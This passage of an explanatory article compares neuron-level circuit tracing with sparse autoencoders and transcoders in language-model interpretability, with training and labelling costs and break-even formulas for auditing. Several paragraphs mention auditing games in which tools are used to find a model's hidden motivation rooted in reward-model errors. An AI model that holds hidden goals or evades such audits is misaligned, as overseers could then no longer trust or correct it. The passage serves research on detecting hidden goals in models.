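The most immediate problem, which Arora and colleagues acknowledge, is that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. They have since built an automated system that traces circuits and describes the results. Other researchers are working on the neurons that do mix concepts. *NeuronScope* (2026) uses several language-model agents to separate a neuron's meanings, then check the description of each against the neuron's activity and revise it. The resulting descriptions predicted activity better than those written in a single pass.

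### Whether this was possible in 2023

Much of the method already existed. With integrated gradients, which dates from 2017, just switching from outputs to activations made circuits about 100 times smaller. Arora and colleagues trace the idea of freezing a transformer's nonlinear parts to work from 2022, and the halving rule to layerwise relevance propagation, an older technique. They were the first to apply RelP to individual neurons and the connections between them, which required neither a dictionary nor any result from one.

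Interpreting the neurons was much harder in 2023. Bricken and colleagues scored neurons in their small model out of 14, and the median score was 0. An OpenAI project started by Cammarata used a language model to label neurons, and found about 1.7% of them interpretable by its most generous measure. Researchers would have learned very little from a circuit of 257 neurons with labels of that quality. The labels for Llama came in 2024 and the J-lens in 2026, and Goodfire's descriptions were written by research agents that did not exist in 2023.

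Newer models may also have neurons that are easier to understand, in which case people who were pessimistic about understanding neurons in 2023 were partly right about the models they had. Cammarata found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an old image model. After improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were interpretable. Arora and colleagues suggest that gated MLPs may have had a similar effect in language models, though they did not test this.

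The work on neurons also benefited from the dictionaries, because Arora and colleagues took the Dallas task, its groups of concepts and part of their tracing method from the transcoder papers. Those papers had shown that this kind of graph could be worth drawing. The missing comparison is harder to excuse. When Ameisen and colleagues introduced cross-layer transcoders in 2025, they compared them with neurons selected by activation size. But according to Arora and colleagues, they did not report the simplest test, which was to run their own tracing method with neurons in place of the transcoder's latents.

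## What the dictionaries cost and when that cost is repaid

Neurons come with the model, but researchers have to train a dictionary and label its latents before they can use it. Published figures cover only part of this work. They range from about 30 hours on one workstation graphics card to a project that stored 110 petabytes of data.

### Training

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) describes three SAEs that Anthropic trained on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. The paper gives no total for training tokens or compute, and Anthropic kept the model's size secret. About 65% of the largest SAE's latents stayed inactive over a sample of 10 million tokens, leaving roughly 12 million active, compared with only 2% inactive in the smallest SAE. The team thought it had probably missed most of the model's concepts.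 Finding them all, in every layer, would have taken much more compute than training Claude 3 Sonnet itself.

Gemma Scope is Google DeepMind's public set of SAEs for every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and a few layers of the 27B model. The paper *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) reports that the project used over 20% of GPT-3's training compute. Google DeepMind's announcement, also titled *Gemma Scope* (2024), puts the figure at about 15% of the compute used to train Gemma 2 9B.

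| Dictionary | Latents | Training tokens | Stored data | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet SAEs | 1M, 4M and 34M | Not published | Not published | Not published |
| Gemma Scope | Over 30M in total | 4 to 16 billion per SAE | About 20 pebibytes | Over 20% of GPT-3's |
| Gemma Scope 2 | 16,000 to 1M per dictionary | Not published | About 110 petabytes | Not published |
| Cross-layer transcoder, Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30M | About 16 billion | Not published | Not published |
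| Cross-layer transcoder, Gemma 2 2B (estimate) | 2M | 1 billion | – | 210 H100 hours |
| Cross-layer transcoder, Gemma 2 9B (estimate) | 5M | 3 billion | – | 3,844 H100 hours |

The estimates in the last two rows come from the Anthropic team that introduced cross-layer transcoders. They assume that an H100, a high-end Nvidia chip, runs at half its maximum speed. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train, so at that speed Gemma Scope would have needed roughly 35,000 H100 hours. At an assumed $3 an hour, that would cost about $100,000.

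A single SAE is far cheaper. Lieberum and colleagues could train one with 131,000 latents at 45 milliseconds per batch of 4,096 tokens on eight of Google's older TPUv3 chips. Training on 8 billion tokens takes about 1.95 million batches, or 24 hours. One H100 would need about 25 hours for the same arithmetic, plus about 40 to run Gemma 2 9B up to its middle layer on all that text. Those 65 hours would cost about $200 at the same assumed price. Storing the activations would take about 100 tebibytes of disk, but researchers can avoid this by training on each batch as the model produces it.

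The cost grows when researchers repeat this for every layer, at several widths and levels of sparsity. Counting each combination separately, Gemma Scope contains more than 2,000 SAEs. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, notes that the cost can limit SAEs to a few layers or models. At the low end, the experiments in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025), which included training SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, should take about 30 hours on an A6000 workstation GPU.

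Google DeepMind announced *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), a set of dictionaries for every layer of the Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The dictionaries have more than a trillion parameters in total. The *Gemma Scope 2* technical paper (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes cross-layer transcoders for only the two smallest models. The number of weights in such a transcoder grows with the square of the number of layers. To save time, the team started its multi-layer dictionaries from single-layer ones it had already trained.

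### Labelling

In July 2024 the research group EleutherAI estimated that labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 latents and checking the labels would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Earlier methods, which checked each label by having a language model predict the latent's activity at every token, would have cost about $200,000. In EleutherAI's method, the model only had to decide which passages activated the latent.

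The price of a label varies with the care taken. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) reports about $0.0002 for a label written in one attempt by GPT-4o mini, and about $0.003 with GPT-4o. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026), Marin-Llobet and Ferrando had an agent test each label on texts that should and should not activate the latent, then revise it. This cost about $0.006 per latent, or up to $0.13 with frontier models. A revised label scored best for 64% of latents with GPT-4o mini and for about 80% with stronger models. Checking labels can cost more than writing them. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025), checking accounted for $45 of the $50 that the researchers spent on 540 latents.

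At these prices, one-attempt labels for Gemma Scope's 30 million latents would cost about $6,000. Revised labels would cost about $180,000, which is more than the estimated cost of the compute. But few investigations need every label. OpenAI's team, for example, looked only at the latents that fine-tuning had strengthened most.

### The break-even point

Suppose a dictionary costs F to train and label. Each investigation then costs d with the dictionary and b with the baseline. If both methods work equally well, the dictionary pays for itself after

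N = F / (b − d)

investigations. If d is at least b, it never does. For illustration, let F be $10,000, b $60 and d $20. Each use saves $40, so the dictionary pays for itself after 250 uses.

The token savings that Jiang and colleagues reported for model diffing suggest how large b − d might be. At an assumed $1 per million tokens, their SAE saved $21.50 to $24.50 when comparing one model with many others, so recovering the cost of a $10,000 dictionary would take more than 400 such comparisons. When they compared just two models, it saved at most $1, so recovering the cost would take at least 10,000 comparisons. If language-model prices fell, it would take even more. HypotheSAEs, by contrast, uses small SAEs that are cheap enough that it cost less than two of its rivals on a single dataset.

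Methods rarely work equally well, however. Let g be the dictionary's success rate minus the baseline's, and V the value of finding one more problem. Then

N = F / (b − d + gV)

provided the bottom line is positive. Keep the same illustrative costs and let V be $5,000. If the dictionary succeeds in 32% of investigations and the baseline in 30%, gV is $100 and the dictionary pays for itself after 72 uses instead of 250. If it succeeds in only 29%, it loses $10 per use and never pays. A better success rate can also justify a more expensive tool. With d at $100 and the two-point advantage, the break-even point is 167 uses.

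An auditor can also use both methods. The dictionary then adds its full cost d to every investigation, and it earns something only when it finds a problem that the baseline missed. If that happens in a share e of investigations,

N = F / (eV − d)

With e at 1%, the illustrative dictionary needs 334 uses to repay its cost, but only two if V is $1 million, as it might be for a dangerous flaw in a widely used model. This is the best economic case for dictionaries in safety work, but e is unknown for released models. The auditor could also spend the same money on more black-box questioning, which did better than SAEs on AuditBench.

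Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that in the 2025 auditing game, auditors without the model's training data found the hidden motivation in 12% to 15% of attempts with an NLA and in less than 3% without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. At a V of $5,000, a nine-point gap is worth $450 per investigation. The SAEs in that test did not reliably raise the success rate, so they could have paid for themselves only by making the audits cheaper.

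*Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a study of a model that predicts molecular structures, compares the savings from filtering latents with the cost of training the dictionaries the filter requires. Having a language model judge 141 latents cost $28.76 and identified 17 interpretable ones. Judging only the latents that reappeared in independently trained dictionaries cost $2.94 and identified nine. This saved about $26, but training the two extra dictionaries would probably have cost more. A simpler filter that used one dictionary would have found 14 of the 17 interpretable latents by judging 25.

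### Reusing a public dictionary

Once somebody has released a dictionary, F is close to zero for everyone else. Balsam, McGrath and colleagues (2025) released the Goodfire SAE in *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*, and later researchers used it for comparing models, for the replicated auditing game and for AuditBench. Those teams only had to run the model and interpret the latents. In October 2026, *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) used Gemma Scope as a comparison, more than two years after Gemma Scope's release. That paper is about improving SAEs, so it is evidence of continued use but not of a safety benefit.

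Developers usually can't reuse a dictionary when they move to a new model. Gemma Scope describes Gemma 2's activations, so Google DeepMind had to train a new collection for Gemma 3. Moving from a base model to its chat version is easier. Smith and colleagues found that fine-tuning an existing SAE on chat data worked about as well for probing as training a new one on that data from scratch, and McDougall and colleagues also fine-tuned existing SAEs to make their chat dictionaries.

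A reused SAE may also lack a concept the audit needs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that auditing agents had won the 2025 game with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, but failed when the SAE's training data left out the documents about reward-model errors.

### What the alternatives cost

| Method | Before the first use | For each use |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | A few hundred labelled examples per concept | Almost nothing |
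| Activation differences | Nothing to train | Running two models on short texts, then interpreting the result |
| Language-model comparison | Nothing to train | 1.3 to 1.7 million tokens in one comparison of two models |
| NLA | 576 H100 hours for a 27-billion-parameter model, plus the initial training on summaries | About 500 generated tokens per activation |
| SAE for one layer | About 65 H100 hours for a 9-billion-parameter model, plus labels | Little computation, then interpreting the latents |

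Each new concept needs its own probe, so a dictionary could in principle take less work overall for someone who needs thousands of concepts. A dictionary can also help when examples are scarce. Templeton and colleagues took seven cases in which an SAE latent had successfully steered Claude 3 Sonnet, then built a steering direction for each by subtracting activations on one or two pairs of examples. The simpler direction worked about as well in two cases and failed in five. But the team had selected cases where the latents worked, and they noted that simpler methods might match SAEs given more examples.

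Activation differences are the least compute-intensive way to compare a model with its fine-tuned copy. Averaging over 50,000 token positions in each of two 9-billion-parameter models takes about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations, or roughly four seconds on an H100 once the models are loaded. Paying an agent to interpret the result would cost more than that GPU time.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained an NLA on Gemma 3 27B for 1.5 days on 16 H100s. At $3 per GPU-hour, that is about $1,700, less than the estimated cost of training a cross-layer transcoder on the much smaller Gemma 2 9B. But they consider it impractical to run an NLA on every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

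### Old spending and new decisions

What an existing dictionary cost to train doesn't matter when deciding whether to use it. If a public SAE covers the model, looking through its latents is worthwhile if the clues found justify the time spent. DeepMind's discovery of the question marks in its training data meets that standard.

Training a new dictionary needs a stronger reason, because the investigator pays F and the model may soon be out of date. A few useful findings could justify the modest expense of one SAE for an open model. A collection covering every layer makes sense mainly when many teams will share it, or when a developer will audit many snapshots of one model. Smith and colleagues suggested looking for much cheaper ways to train dictionaries, even at some loss of quality. Under the formula, halving F halves the number of uses needed, but this doesn't help if the dictionary is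 worse than the baseline.

It is harder to say whether the past spending was worth it, because the published figures leave out salaries. Anthropic's interpretability team had 18 people in May 2024, and scaling SAEs had been one of its main priorities. Ten researchers at an illustrative $300,000 a year each would cost 30 times as much as the estimated compute for Gemma Scope. Smith and colleagues wrote that the field's large investment had been most justified by the hope that SAEs would transform interpretability, and by that standard the spending has not paid off.

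Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 nine months after deciding that the field had probably over-invested in sparse autoencoders (SAEs). All six people who wrote the technical paper had also signed the earlier post. They were still interested in using dictionaries to trace circuits and debug strange behaviour, but less interested in inventing new kinds of SAE. In the announcement, Google DeepMind credits the first release with enabling research on hallucinations, on secrets stored in models and on training safer models, but does not say whether simpler methods could have supported the same research.

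Some benefits of the work on sparse dictionaries may outlast the dictionaries themselves. Neuronpedia hosted Gemma Scope's public demonstration in 2024 and became open source in March 2025. By late 2026 it also offered NLAs, the Jacobian lens and a viewer for more than 36,000 attention heads, none of which requires a sparse dictionary. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's labelling agent works on neurons as well as SAE latents. The research on neuron circuits for Dallas and Austin began with a question from the transcoder papers.

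It is unclear how much credit the dictionaries deserve for this. EleutherAI adapted its labelling method from earlier work on neurons, so automated labelling did not begin with SAEs. Researchers might also have built a similar platform around neurons or probes if the money had gone there. The shared tools and questions help justify the past spending, but they are a poor reason to train another dictionary, because researchers already have them.
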